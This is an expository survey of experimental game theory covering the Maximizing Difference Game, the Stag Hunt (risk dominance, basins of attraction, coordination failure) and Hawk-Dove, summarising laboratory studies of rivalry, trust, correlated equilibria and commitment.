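Psychologists in the 1960s designed the Maximizing Difference Game to detect rivalry. Defecting can never raise a player's own score in this game, but it can improve the score relative to the other player's. Solomon and Kaufmann (1972), in *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy*, used this version:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
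|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |

P and S are both 0, so the game lies on the border between Harmony and the Stag Hunt. A player who defects against a cooperator gives up 5 points to finish 5 ahead. Defecting against a defector loses no points and keeps the other player from getting ahead. The envy threshold is therefore zero, meaning that any dislike of being behind makes defecting the better response to a defector. Mutual defection is an equilibrium even without envy, so defecting is weaker evidence against self-interest here than in a strict Harmony game.

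In 1966, Charles McClintock and Steven McNeel published two studies of rewards in experimental games, *Reward level and game playing behavior* and a companion study that also covered feedback about scores. Solomon and Kaufmann report that players in the companion study cooperated more for a large money reward, 12 cents a trial, than for a small one. In their own version, Solomon and Kaufmann raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to strengthen the incentive.

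The participants were 200 students aged about 14 at two high schools in suburban Toronto, who each played five trials. They believed they were playing a partner in the next room, but the experimenter supplied the partner's answers, which were always "cooperate" for half the students and always "defect" for the rest. Some students played for points alone and others for one cent a point, and they were told which applied to their partner. The table gives the share of competitive choices (defections) in the last four trials when both players had the same kind of reward.

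| Reward and partner | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Points, partner always cooperates | 47% | 53% |
| Points, partner always defects | 68% | 68% |
| Money, partner always cooperates | 36% | 16% |
| Money, partner always defects | 39% | 61% |

Students playing only for points defected about half the time on partners who had cooperated on every trial so far. Paying students for their points reduced this, most clearly at the second school. One possible reason is that some students were trying to outscore their partners, and did so less when defecting meant losing money. Money may also have made students more attentive.

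At the first school, students playing for points cooperated more if they believed their partner was playing for money. Their own rewards and the rules were the same either way, so the difference suggests they considered what the partner stood to lose. However, Solomon and Kaufmann assigned each reward condition to a whole classroom, so differences between classes could explain both this result and the effect of money. The comparison between cooperative and competitive partners is more reliable because they varied the partner within each classroom.

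### Rivalry, confusion or distrust

Cooperating is the best choice in Harmony, so choosing by mistake can only increase defection. People who choose at random defect half the time, so random choice could explain a defection rate of 20% if 40% of choices were random. Some misunderstandings would not cause defection, though. A player who mistook the other player's payoffs for their own would still cooperate in the Harmony table, because cooperating gives the other player more. Random choice also doesn't explain why Solomon and Kaufmann's students responded to their partner's behaviour.

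In a strict Harmony game, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff even against a defector, so distrust alone does not explain defection. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest lack of trust as one possible motive of their "Envious" group, along with envy and status-seeking. Distrust would lead these players to defect only if they also cared about the other player's score or misunderstood the payoffs.

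*The Sharing Game* (Kennelly and Fantino, 2007) removed distrust by letting only one person choose. In its first experiment, 200 students in California chose 20 times between options such as 7 points for themselves and 9 for the other player, or 5 for themselves and 3 for the other. Students who were paid 7 cents a point chose the option that gave them more points in 59% of trials, compared with 39% for those who played only for points. People will give up payoffs to change their relative position even when the other player cannot affect their payoffs.

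Many of these choices were not attempts to win, since the most common strategy was to take each option about half the time, which left both players with roughly equal totals. The Sharing Game also gives envious people more reason than Harmony does to take the lower payoff, because its higher-paying option put the student behind, while mutual cooperation in Harmony gives both players the same payoff.

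Displaying the other player's running score made no difference. Students maximised their own payoff in 48% of choices when the score was visible and 49% when it was hidden. Kennelly and Fantino note that David Messick and Charles McClintock also found no significant effect of displaying scores in 1968, in a game where both players made choices. It also made no difference whether students thought the other player was a person or a computer. Some people may compete even with a computer, so a computer opponent is a poor control for confusion.

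A better design would keep the cost of defecting constant and change only who finishes ahead. Defecting costs exactly 2 in all three of these Harmony games, whatever the other player does:

| R | T | S | P | Lead from defecting on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

People who choose at random should defect equally often in all three games, while those who defect out of rivalry should do so more often as the lead grows. Kindness should make defection less common down the table, because defecting takes 1 from the other player in the top row, 3 in the middle and 8 in the bottom. An increase in defection down the table would therefore be strong evidence of rivalry.

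The experimenter could separate envy from a liking for being ahead by having the second player choose after seeing the first player's choice. Distrust then can't explain what the second player does. A second player who defects only after a defection is avoiding being behind, while one who defects after cooperation accepts a lower payoff to get ahead. Asking participants about the payoffs before play would help to identify those who had misunderstood the game.

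## Stag Hunt: risk without temptation

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but a hunter who sees a hare will leave to chase it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns the story into a game for two players. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3, whatever the other does. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 4 each, and one who tries alone gets nothing.

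In the usual notation, R is 4, T and P are both 3, and S is 0. Temptation (T − R) is −1, so a hunter who is sure that the other will stay has no reason to leave. Risk (P − S) is 3, so a hunter who is sure that the other will leave should leave too. The only obstacle to mutual cooperation is doubt about what the other player will do, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player does better by defecting even when sure that the other will cooperate.

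The hunt can fail even if neither hunter is greedy or hostile. Each may leave because they expect the other to leave. Both then turn out to be right, and neither could have done better by staying when the other left.

Skyrms finds the same structure in two examples from the philosopher David Hume. Two men in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, so a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but Hume thought it impossible for a thousand people to do so. If a project needs everyone, each person has to trust all the others. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 3/4. Suppose each of the other hunters independently keeps hunting stag with probability 0.9. A hunter with two partners should stay, because both will stay with probability 0.81, but with a third partner that probability falls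 to 0.73 and the hunter should leave.

Skyrms treats the Stag Hunt as a model of the social contract. People may all prefer a new arrangement to the present one, yet anyone who works for it alone ends up worse off. He adds that the prospect of meeting again can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, though the players still need to trust each other.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Mutual stag and mutual hare are both equilibria, so identifying the equilibria isn't enough to predict which one players will reach. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria.

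An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it pays both players more than any other equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt this is always mutual stag, because R is greater than P. The argument for choosing it is that both players see the same payoff table and prefer the same equilibrium, and each can work out that the other prefers it too.

The risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, so it suits a player who has no idea what the other will choose. In Skyrms's game, stag averages 2 against such an opponent and hare averages 3, so hare is risk dominant even though stag is payoff dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict.

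Risk dominance can also be determined by comparing losses. A player who switches to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses R − T, and a player who switches to stag while the other keeps hunting hare loses P − S. The action with the larger loss from switching away is risk dominant. Payoff dominance depends instead on R − P, which appears in neither loss, so mutual stag can have a much higher payoff than mutual hare even when hare is risk dominant.

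*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) uses an example to illustrate the weakness of relying on payoff dominance. Two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0 each, and players who choose differently get −1 each. Stag is the better choice if the other player is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. If the payoff for hunting stag alone falls to −100, mutual stag is still payoff dominant, but a player now has to be more than 98% sure that the other will hunt stag. Two players who both favour mutual stag might still lack that confidence.

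### The basin of attraction of stag

Risk dominance sorts games into two classes, but players may also respond to how much doubt stag can withstand. The basin of attraction of stag measures this. It is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best response, which is 1 − q*, where q* is the break-even probability of cooperation. In terms of the two losses,

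basin of stag = (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Stag is risk dominant when its basin is above one half. Two games from the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues both have an R of 90 and a P of 60, but stag is risk dominant in only one of them.

| | T = 45, S = 30 | T = 65, S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from leaving mutual stag (R − T) | 45 | 25 |
| Loss from leaving mutual hare (P − S) | 30 | 40 |
| Basin of stag | 45/75 = 0.6 | 25/65 = 0.385 |
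| Average for stag against a coin-tosser | 60 | 55 |
| Average for hare against a coin-tosser | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Risk-dominant action | stag | hare |

In the first game, T is below P, so it is a Stag Hunt only under the looser definition.

The term "basin of attraction" comes from the study of populations that change over time. Suppose people in a large population meet at random and gradually switch to whichever action gives the higher payoff. Stag spreads if the share of hare hunters is smaller than the basin of stag, and hare spreads if it is larger. In Skyrms's game the basin is 1/4, so stag spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already hunt it.

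A population of hare hunters therefore can't reach mutual stag by small steps. Skyrms considers random changes of strategy, which can move the population in either direction. The population leaves mutual stag if just over a quarter of its members switch at random, but it leaves mutual hare only if over three quarters do. When random changes are rare, the larger shift is far less likely, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

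Letting people choose their partners changes this result. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, agents become more likely to return to partners who have brought them high payoffs. Stag hunters learn to meet other stag hunters, and hare hunters end up with each other. If agents also sometimes copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than strategies, stag hunting gradually takes over. If they instead choose the best response to their last partner's action, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

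### Early experiments and the slide towards hare

*Communication in coordination games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) was the first experimental study of the game. Two stag hunters got 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter got 0, and a hare hunter got 800 whatever the other player did. The basin of stag was 0.2, so hunting stag was a best response only for players who were at least 80% sure their partner would do the same. Players changed partners from round to round.

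*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compiled data from ten experiments in which 57% of these players chose stag in the first of 22 rounds and 3% did in the last. The first-round share was well below the 80% needed to make stag the better choice, so players who learned from their results had reason to switch to hare, which helps explain the decline.

Letting both players send a message before choosing solved the problem completely, but letting only one do so did not. *When and Why?*, a review of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), discusses a conjecture by the game theorist Robert Aumann about when such messages are believable. If T equals P, as in this game, a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading the other player to hunt stag. If T is above P, a hare hunter does gain from it, so a promise to hunt stag may be a lie, even though neither player is tempted to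 hunt hare when the other hunts stag. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested this in 2001 by comparing the game above with one in which T was 900 and P was 700. Their results supported the conjecture, as did another experiment by Gary Charness.

### Incentives or relative riskiness?

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) asked whether behaviour differs between games with the same basin. In all three of their games, R was 45, S was 0 and the basin of stag was 0.2. The games differed in the optimisation premium, their term for how much a player gains by choosing the best response rather than the other action. For example, the gain from choosing hare depends on q, the probability that the other player hunts stag.

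| T | P | R − T | P − S | Gain from choosing hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 × (0.8 − q) |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 × (0.8 − q) |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 × (0.8 − q) |

The gain from choosing stag changes sign at q = 0.8 in every game, so a player with given beliefs has the same best response in all three. The size of the loss from a wrong choice differs, however. At q = 0.6, choosing stag earns 3 less than choosing hare in the first game, 5 less in the second and 10 less in the third. Players who respond more strongly to larger differences should therefore move away from stag faster in the third game.

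Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. In Silva's data, the average rate of choosing stag across all three games fell from 62.5% to about 24%. When the premium was larger, players responded more strongly to their beliefs, their behaviour settled faster, and they chose hare more often.

But the relative riskiness of the two actions also changed along with the premium. Dimitri Dubois, Marc Willinger and Phu Nguyen Van (2012) measured it by comparing the range of payoffs that each action can give. Hare gives T or P, and stag gives R or S, so they divided the distance between T and P by the distance between R and S. In the three games above, this ratio is 0.67, 0.44 and 0.11. Hare therefore looked safest compared with stag in the game with the largest premium.

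Dubois and colleagues varied the riskiness ratio and the premium separately. They too used three games with a basin of 0.2, with 64 people playing each game for 75 rounds. When they lowered the ratio and kept the premium constant, players chose stag much less often. Raising the premium while keeping the ratio constant didn't change how often they chose it. A larger premium still made players more responsive to earlier rounds, as Battalio and colleagues had found. This is good evidence that the premium affects how players learn, but that something closer to relative riskiness produced the difference in how often they chose stag.

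The two games in their last comparison differed only in the scale of the payoffs, so the result also suggests that larger stakes alone don't make people choose stag more or less often, at least at this basin size.

### Eight experiments together

To compare games with different basins, Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight earlier experiments, including those by Cooper, Battalio, Dubois and their colleagues. The data covered 970 people across 18 combinations of the four payoffs. Players could not communicate and did not keep the same partner throughout.

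Players chose stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this relationship was stronger in the eighth period than in the first. In both treatments where stag was risk dominant, most players chose it in the eighth period. Where it was not, the share of players choosing stag in that period ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions, with some groups coordinating perfectly on stag.

The basin didn't explain all of the variation either. Several experiments used a basin of exactly 0.2 and got very different results. Players hunted stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more times, even though the computer kept changing their partners, but the experiments also differed in other ways. And 72% of the treatments had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so there was little data on larger ones.

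### Sixteen games on one screen

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a new experiment that covered basins from 0.091 to 0.765. R stayed at 90 and P at 60, while T and S each took four values, which made 16 games. In each of 15 periods, 70 students at Brown University saw all 16 games on one screen and chose an action in each. Each student had the same partner for every game in a period and never met that partner again. At the end, the computer picked one game from one period for payment, at 35 dollars per 100 points.

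Each cell below gives the basin of stag, followed by the percentage of students who chose stag in the first and last periods.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 0.200: 60 → 50 | 0.143: 51 → 21 | 0.111: 39 → 11 | 0.091: 40 → 9 |
| **T = 65** | 0.556: 73 → 84 | 0.455: 56 → 36 | 0.385: 47 → 20 | 0.333: 44 → 10 |
| **T = 45** | 0.692: 84 → 96 | 0.600: 74 → 80 | 0.529: 59 → 40 | 0.474: 43 → 19 |
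| **T = 25** | 0.765: 84 → 97 | 0.684: 81 → 96 | 0.619: 73 → 91 | 0.565: 63 → 57 |

Across the 16 games, stag fell from 61% of choices in the first period to 51% in the last. The overall change was small because large changes in individual games partly cancelled out. By the last period, stag rates ranged from about 9% in one game to 97% in another. Most students chose stag in 11 games at the start but in only 7 at the end.

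Best responses to the first-period rates predict the direction of these changes in 13 of the 16 games. Stag earns more on average, and should spread, when the share of students choosing it is above the break-even probability; otherwise it should decline. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, for instance, 47% of students chose stag at first, below the 61.5% needed to break even, and the share fell to 20%. In the other three games, stag should have spread but declined. One of them started barely above the break-even point. In the other two, the combined rate hides differences between the four sessions, and students never played against anyone from another session.

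Stag did not always prevail when it was risk dominant. When T was 45 and S was 20, stag was risk dominant, but only 40% of students chose it in the last period, compared with 50% when T was 85 and S was 40, where hare was clearly risk dominant. Results could also vary widely between sessions of the same game. With T = 25 and S = 10, one session reached over 90% stag and another fell below 20%.

Risk dominance was not necessary either, since some groups in both the earlier data and the new experiment reached high rates of stag without it. But it did matter in the new experiment, where the size of the basin made little difference when hare was risk dominant and a large difference when stag was.

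### Fear of chance or doubt about people

Hare might also be popular because people dislike variable payoffs. When T is 65 and S is 20, stag yields 90 or 20, while hare yields 65 or 60. A risk-averse player may prefer hare even when stag yields more on average. For such a player, the basin of stag is smaller than the formula gives.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation with a payment method that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced in 1979. Another 70 students played the same 16 games, but their points determined their chance of winning 35 dollars. Each point added one percentage point, so a student with 60 points had a 60% chance. A player who maximises expected utility should therefore maximise average points, however much they dislike gambling with money.

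Choices hardly changed. How often people chose stag differed significantly from the first group in 3 of the 16 games in the first period and in none by the last. Ordinary risk aversion is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the method assumes that people treat a one-point increase in probability the same way at any level.

People may also respond differently to doubt about another person than to doubt about a random draw. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to compare the two. Participants state what certain sum they would value as much as the chance to play a Stag Hunt, then do the same for lotteries with the same possible payoffs, some with known probabilities and some with unknown ones. The comparison can separate a person's attitude towards relying on someone else from their attitude towards chance.

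### Playing one game at a time

In the new experiment, students chose stag less often at intermediate basin sizes than in earlier studies, possibly because they had to deal with 16 games at once. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore had other groups play just one game for 15 periods, with a basin of either 0.6 or 0.385.

Students chose stag more often in both games when they played one game at a time. In the game with a basin of 0.6, the gap opened after the first two periods. In the other game, the gap was significant from the start and then widened. Students who played only this game reached high rates of stag even though hare was risk dominant, while those who played it alongside 15 other games mostly abandoned stag.

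The payoffs were identical, so something about the setting must have changed the students' choices. To test whether it was complexity, Dal Bó and colleagues expanded the two single games from two actions to five, adding three choices between hare and stag. The results resembled those of the simple versions, so the number of actions and equilibria probably wasn't the cause.

The evidence that the games influenced one another was better. On the screen with 16 games, students chose stag more often in a game whose neighbours had large basins. The effect was significant in the first period but not in the last. A student who thinks hare is the right choice in one game may think the same in the next, or may expect the other player to. That would make stag less common in the intermediate games, where a small change in expectations can reverse the best response.

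### Is coordination failure the rule?

"Coordination failure" can mean that players choose different actions, or that they settle on the worse equilibrium. The debate about these experiments is mostly about the second meaning. The economist Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that such failure is common, but Devetag and Ortmann argue that it is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

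The pessimistic view rests partly on the experiment by Cooper and colleagues and partly on experiments with larger groups. In a 1990 study by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest number in the group. If everyone chose 7, each got $1.30. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents. The groups quickly fell to the worst equilibrium, in which everyone chose 1 and got 70 cents. Pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium, which supports Hume's view that two people can succeed where a crowd can't.

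Devetag and Ortmann respond that many changes to these designs increase cooperation, including letting players communicate and keeping them with the same partner. In a 2001 experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60% of players chose stag in the first round if they knew they would keep their partner, compared with 30% if partners changed. Players couldn't yet have learned anything about their partners, so they may have chosen stag to show that they were willing to cooperate.

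Their most striking example is an experiment from 2000 by Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Groups of eight played 75 rounds in changing pairs. Mutual stag always had the same payoff, but the computer drew a new payoff for hare each round, anywhere from nothing to the full value of mutual stag. It also rearranged the labels so that players couldn't repeat the same button press. In the first ten rounds, players chose stag 65% of the time when hare was risk dominant. By the last ten rounds, this had risen to about 90%. The changing payoffs may have led players to look for a general rule, and "choose the equilibrium that is better for both" is an easy one to find. Players also met each partner about ten times, which gave them some reason to build trust.

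Silva's data appear to support the pessimists. In 77% of the 182 sessions, at least half the players chose stag in the first round, but in 71% at least half chose hare in the last. Only 18% of sessions ended with at least 80% of players choosing stag. However, Silva deliberately collected games in which payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, and excluded experiments with communication or fixed partners. Stag should do worst under the conditions that remain.

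Neither collection of experiments can establish how often coordination fails in general, because the answer depends on which payoffs and conditions researchers choose to study. Devetag and Ortmann base their claim about life outside the laboratory on the observation that people there can often talk and meet again. That is plausible for colleagues or neighbours, but less so for a thousand strangers deciding whether to withdraw their savings from a bank. The two reviewers concede that a survey of experiments can't settle the question.

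### What individuals respond to

Two games from a 2022 experiment by Ryan Kendall expose a gap in all the measures described so far. Subtracting S from every payoff makes the games easy to compare.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 14 | 84 |
| T | 3 | 73 |
| P | 13 | 13 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| R − T | 11 | 11 |
| P − S | 13 | 13 |
| R − P | 1 | 71 |

The two games have the same basin of stag (0.458), optimisation premium and relative riskiness. A player who cares only about their own average payoff has the same reason to choose hare in each game, whatever they believe about the other player. Yet Silva reports that 64% of players chose stag in the first round of Game 1 and 81% in the first round of Game 2. By round 75, the rates were 50% and 88%.

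Mutual stag pays only 1 more than mutual hare in Game 1, but 71 more in Game 2. Players may think the larger reward makes the other player more likely to choose stag, in which case the payoffs affect their beliefs rather than their best responses. Kindness could have the same effect. In Game 2, choosing stag instead of hare raises the other player's payoff by 84 if they hunt stag and by 60 if they hunt hare. In Game 1, it raises a stag hunter's payoff by 14 but lowers a hare hunter's by 10. Kendall emphasises this effect on the other player's payoff. Silva thinks the gap between the two equilibrium payoffs is what matters, and finds that Kendall's measure does not significantly predict choices across the ten experiments.

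Silva proposes a measure called relative salience, which weighs the higher payoff of stag against the lower risk of hare. First, rescale the payoffs so that R is 1 and S is 0, and write p and t for the new values of P and T. Then

relative salience = [e / (e + eᵖ)] ÷ [eᵖ / (eᵖ + e¹⁻ᵗ)]

where e is about 2.718. The first fraction grows as mutual stag becomes better than mutual hare. The second grows as the loss from leaving mutual hare becomes larger compared with the loss from leaving mutual stag. A result above 1 favours stag. It is 0.85 for the game of Cooper and colleagues, 0.97 for Kendall's Game 1 and 1.38 for Game 2.

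Across 33 games and about 2,500 players, an increase of 0.1 in relative salience went with a rise in stag choices of about 4 percentage points in the first round and 8 in the last. In the last round, relative salience predicted choices better than the basin, the optimisation premium or relative riskiness. Most players ended up choosing hare when relative salience was below 1, but stag generally kept a majority only when it was above about 1.15. The test is not fully independent, because Kendall's games helped to motivate the measure and were also part of the data. When Silva included all the rival measures together, relative salience no longer significantly predicted first-round choices.

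An experiment by Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, separated payoff dominance from risk dominance and found that each had its own effect on people's choices.

People also differ in how much doubt they will tolerate. Silva notes that most participants in the experiment with 16 games behaved as if they had a personal threshold, choosing stag whenever its basin was large enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag are also more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, and suggest that uncertainty about other players deters stag choosers less.

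## Hawk-Dove: temptation when mutual defection is worst

In Hawk-Dove, temptation is positive but risk is negative, so each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Two stories have these payoffs, one about a fight and the other about a blocked road.

### A fight over a prize

In Maynard Smith and Price's contest, two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two doves each get half the prize on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove retreats unhurt with nothing. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2.

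| | Other is a dove | Other is a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove (cooperate)** | R = V/2 | S = 0 |
| **Hawk (defect)** | T = V | P = (V − C)/2 |

Temptation is V/2, and risk is (V − C)/2, which is negative when an injury costs more than the prize is worth.

Suppose a share h of the population are hawks and animals meet at random. The gain from being a hawk rather than a dove is

(1 − h) × V/2 + h × (V − C)/2 = (V − hC)/2

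Hawks do better than doves when the share of hawks, h, is below V/C and worse when it is above, so the equilibrium share is V/C. If the harm from an injury is three times the value of the prize, a third of the population will be hawks. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) notes that this share can arise if every animal plays hawk with probability V/C, if a fraction V/C of them always play hawk, or if the population combines the two.

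At equilibrium, doubling C, the harm from an injury, halves the average loss from fighting. Two hawks meet with probability (V/C)², and their fight lowers their combined payoff by C, so the average loss per animal is V²/(2C). When C doubles, each fight does twice the harm, but hawks become half as common and fights a quarter as common.

A hawk never gets a lower payoff than its opponent, since it ties with other hawks and beats doves. A player who only wants to avoid falling behind should therefore always play hawk, but against another hawk it would get a higher payoff by playing dove.

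### The snowdrift

In the Snowdrift story, two drivers face each other across a pile of snow. Each can shovel or wait in the car. A clear road is worth b to each driver, and clearing it costs c in effort, which the drivers split if both shovel. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give these payoffs:

| | Other shovels | Other waits |
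|---|---|---|
| **Shovel (cooperate)** | R = b − c/2 | S = b − c |
| **Wait (defect)** | T = b | P = 0 |

Temptation is c/2, the share of the work that a driver avoids by waiting. Risk is c − b, which is negative if the road is worth clearing alone. Setting the gain from defecting to zero gives the share of cooperators in equilibrium:

q* = 1 − c / (2b − c)

If b is 300 and c is 200, half the drivers shovel and the average payoff is 150. Each driver would get 200 if everyone shovelled.

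### When one player yields

In both stories, T + S equals 2R. A hawk and a dove get V + 0 between them, the same total as two doves, because the prize is the same size whoever takes it. A driver who shovels and one who waits get b + (b − c), the same total as two who share the work, because the snow takes the same effort whoever clears it. If only one player defects, this therefore changes only how the total is divided. The total falls only if both defect, by C in the fight and by 2b − c in the snowdrift.

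Not every Hawk-Dove game has this property. In the example table, T + S is 19 and 2R is 20. Both stories narrowly fail to meet definitions that require 2R to be greater than T + S.

Each story turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma if mutual defection becomes better than yielding alone. This happens in the contest when C is below V, and in the snowdrift when c is between b and 2b. Shovelling alone then takes more effort than the cleared road is worth, but sharing the work is still worthwhile. If c is above 2b, clearing the road isn't worth the effort even when two people share it.

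| Story | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, V = 12, C = 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | −3 | Hawk-Dove |
| Fight, V = 12, C = 8 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Snowdrift, b = 300, c = 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | Hawk-Dove |
| Snowdrift, b = 300, c = 400 | 300 | 100 | −100 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

### Each player wants the other to yield

Hawk-Dove players disagree about which equilibrium is best, unlike stag hunters, who agree and are kept from it only by doubt about each other. In the example table, the lone defector gets 12 and the lone cooperator gets 7, so each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other cooperates. Defecting is also the risky action in Hawk-Dove, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. A player who fears that the other will defect therefore has a reason to cooperate, while in Stag Hunt the same fear is a reason to defect.

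The name Chicken comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Researchers have used the game to study nuclear deterrence, industrial disputes and conflicts over territory, as Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) note in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*.

Identical players cannot easily reach either unequal equilibrium. They face the same payoffs and have the same information, so any reason for one to defect is also a reason for the other. The only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule is the mixed one. In the example table, each player's expected payoff there is 8.5, while the two players' payoffs in an unequal equilibrium average 9.5. To do better than the mixed equilibrium, the players need something that distinguishes them, such as a signal, a commitment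 by one of them or a difference in role.

Animals can use differences in size in this way. When funnel-web spiders fight over a web, they vibrate it early in the fight, which reveals which spider is heavier. The lighter one then retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can make a likely loser win.

### Signals that recommend an action

In Hawk-Dove, players can agree to let a coin toss decide who yields, and neither gains by breaking the agreement afterwards. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested signals of this kind in a game of Chicken with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. The mixed equilibrium gives each player 5.4 on average, and a coin toss would raise this to 6.

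Players can do better still with private recommendations, as Robert Aumann showed in 1974. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only Row defects, only Column defects, or both cooperate. The mediator then tells each player their own action but not the other's. A player told to defect knows that the other was told to cooperate, so defecting yields 9 and cooperating 7. A player told to cooperate knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to defect or to cooperate, so cooperating averages 5 and defecting 4.5. Each player therefore does best to follow their instructions if they expect the other to do so, and when both follow them, each averages 6.33.

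The secrecy is essential. If the players knew that both had instructions to cooperate, each would want to defect.

Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The odds of the recommendations are set so that each player does best to follow their own, provided that the other does too. Some correlated equilibria are worse for the players than a coin toss. Duffy and Feltovich compared three correlated equilibria with a fourth arrangement that would give high payoffs if both players followed it but was not an equilibrium. They announced the odds publicly and gave each player a private recommendation.

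The 192 participants, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, played 40 rounds against changing opponents and received recommendations in half of the rounds. The table compares how often they followed the recommendations with how often their choices would have matched the recommendations by chance if they had played the mixed equilibrium.

| Odds of the recommendations | Average payoff if all follow | Equilibrium? | Followed | Matched by chance |
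|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defects: 100% | 6 | yes | 67% | 50% |
| One defects: 67%; both cooperate: 33% | 6.33 | yes | 73% | 53% |
| One defects: 80%; both defect: 20% | 4.8 | yes | 54% | 48% |
| One defects: 20%; both cooperate: 80% | 6.8 | no | 60% | 58% |

Players followed recommendations well above the chance rate only when the arrangement was an equilibrium and its expected payoff was at least as high as that of a coin toss. They largely ignored the other two arrangements, so they were not simply obeying the experimenters. The result for the bad equilibrium also shows a limit of the theory. Following the recommendation was the best response there too, but only for players who expected others to follow, and they had little reason to expect that when following would make everyone worse off.

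Even good recommendations had a modest effect on earnings. Players earned an average of 5.39 without recommendations, 5.65 when exactly one player was told to defect, and 5.44 under Aumann's arrangement. The differences between the four arrangements were not statistically significant.

When every recommendation was for one player to yield and the other to defect, 78% of those advised to yield did so, but only 57% of those advised to defect did. Defecting pays more in this game if the other player yields with a probability above 60%, so many players gave up money by yielding instead. They may have doubted that the other player would yield, or disliked taking the larger share.

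### Commitment, and whether people resent it

A player can also get the other to yield by defecting first, as long as the other can see it. If Row has already defected in the example table, Column gets 7 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Column should cooperate, which leaves Row with 12. A driver in Chicken could do this by visibly locking the steering wheel.

This tactic depends on risk being negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a committed defector is to defect too, and in the Stag Hunt a player would rather commit to cooperating. Even in Chicken, the tactic works only if the other player notices the commitment in time and believes it. If both players commit before seeing the other's move, they get the worst outcome, so the advantage of committing first can make a crash more likely.

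Commitment can also fail if people would rather accept a loss than let someone exploit them. Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, asked 94 students in Bari, Italy, how they would respond to each action. The prize was 20,000 lire, about 10 euros. Two doves split it equally, a hawk got three quarters of it against a dove, and two hawks got nothing. The students' answers determined what they earned.

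Most students yielded to a hawk. In response, 83% chose dove or leaned towards it, and 11% chose hawk or leaned towards it. The researchers sorted the students by their answers to both actions:

- 53% did the opposite of the other player, which earns the most money.
- 30% always played dove.
- 6% always played hawk.
- 5% matched the other player, returning kindness for kindness and hostility for hostility.

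The remaining students gave answers that fitted none of these types.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for envy predicts more resistance. Answering a hawk with hawk gives up a quarter of the prize but closes a gap of half the prize, so it is worthwhile for anyone whose α is above 1/2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumed values, that is 40% of people. The 30% of students who always played dove don't fit the model's assumptions either, because they minded being ahead more than being behind.

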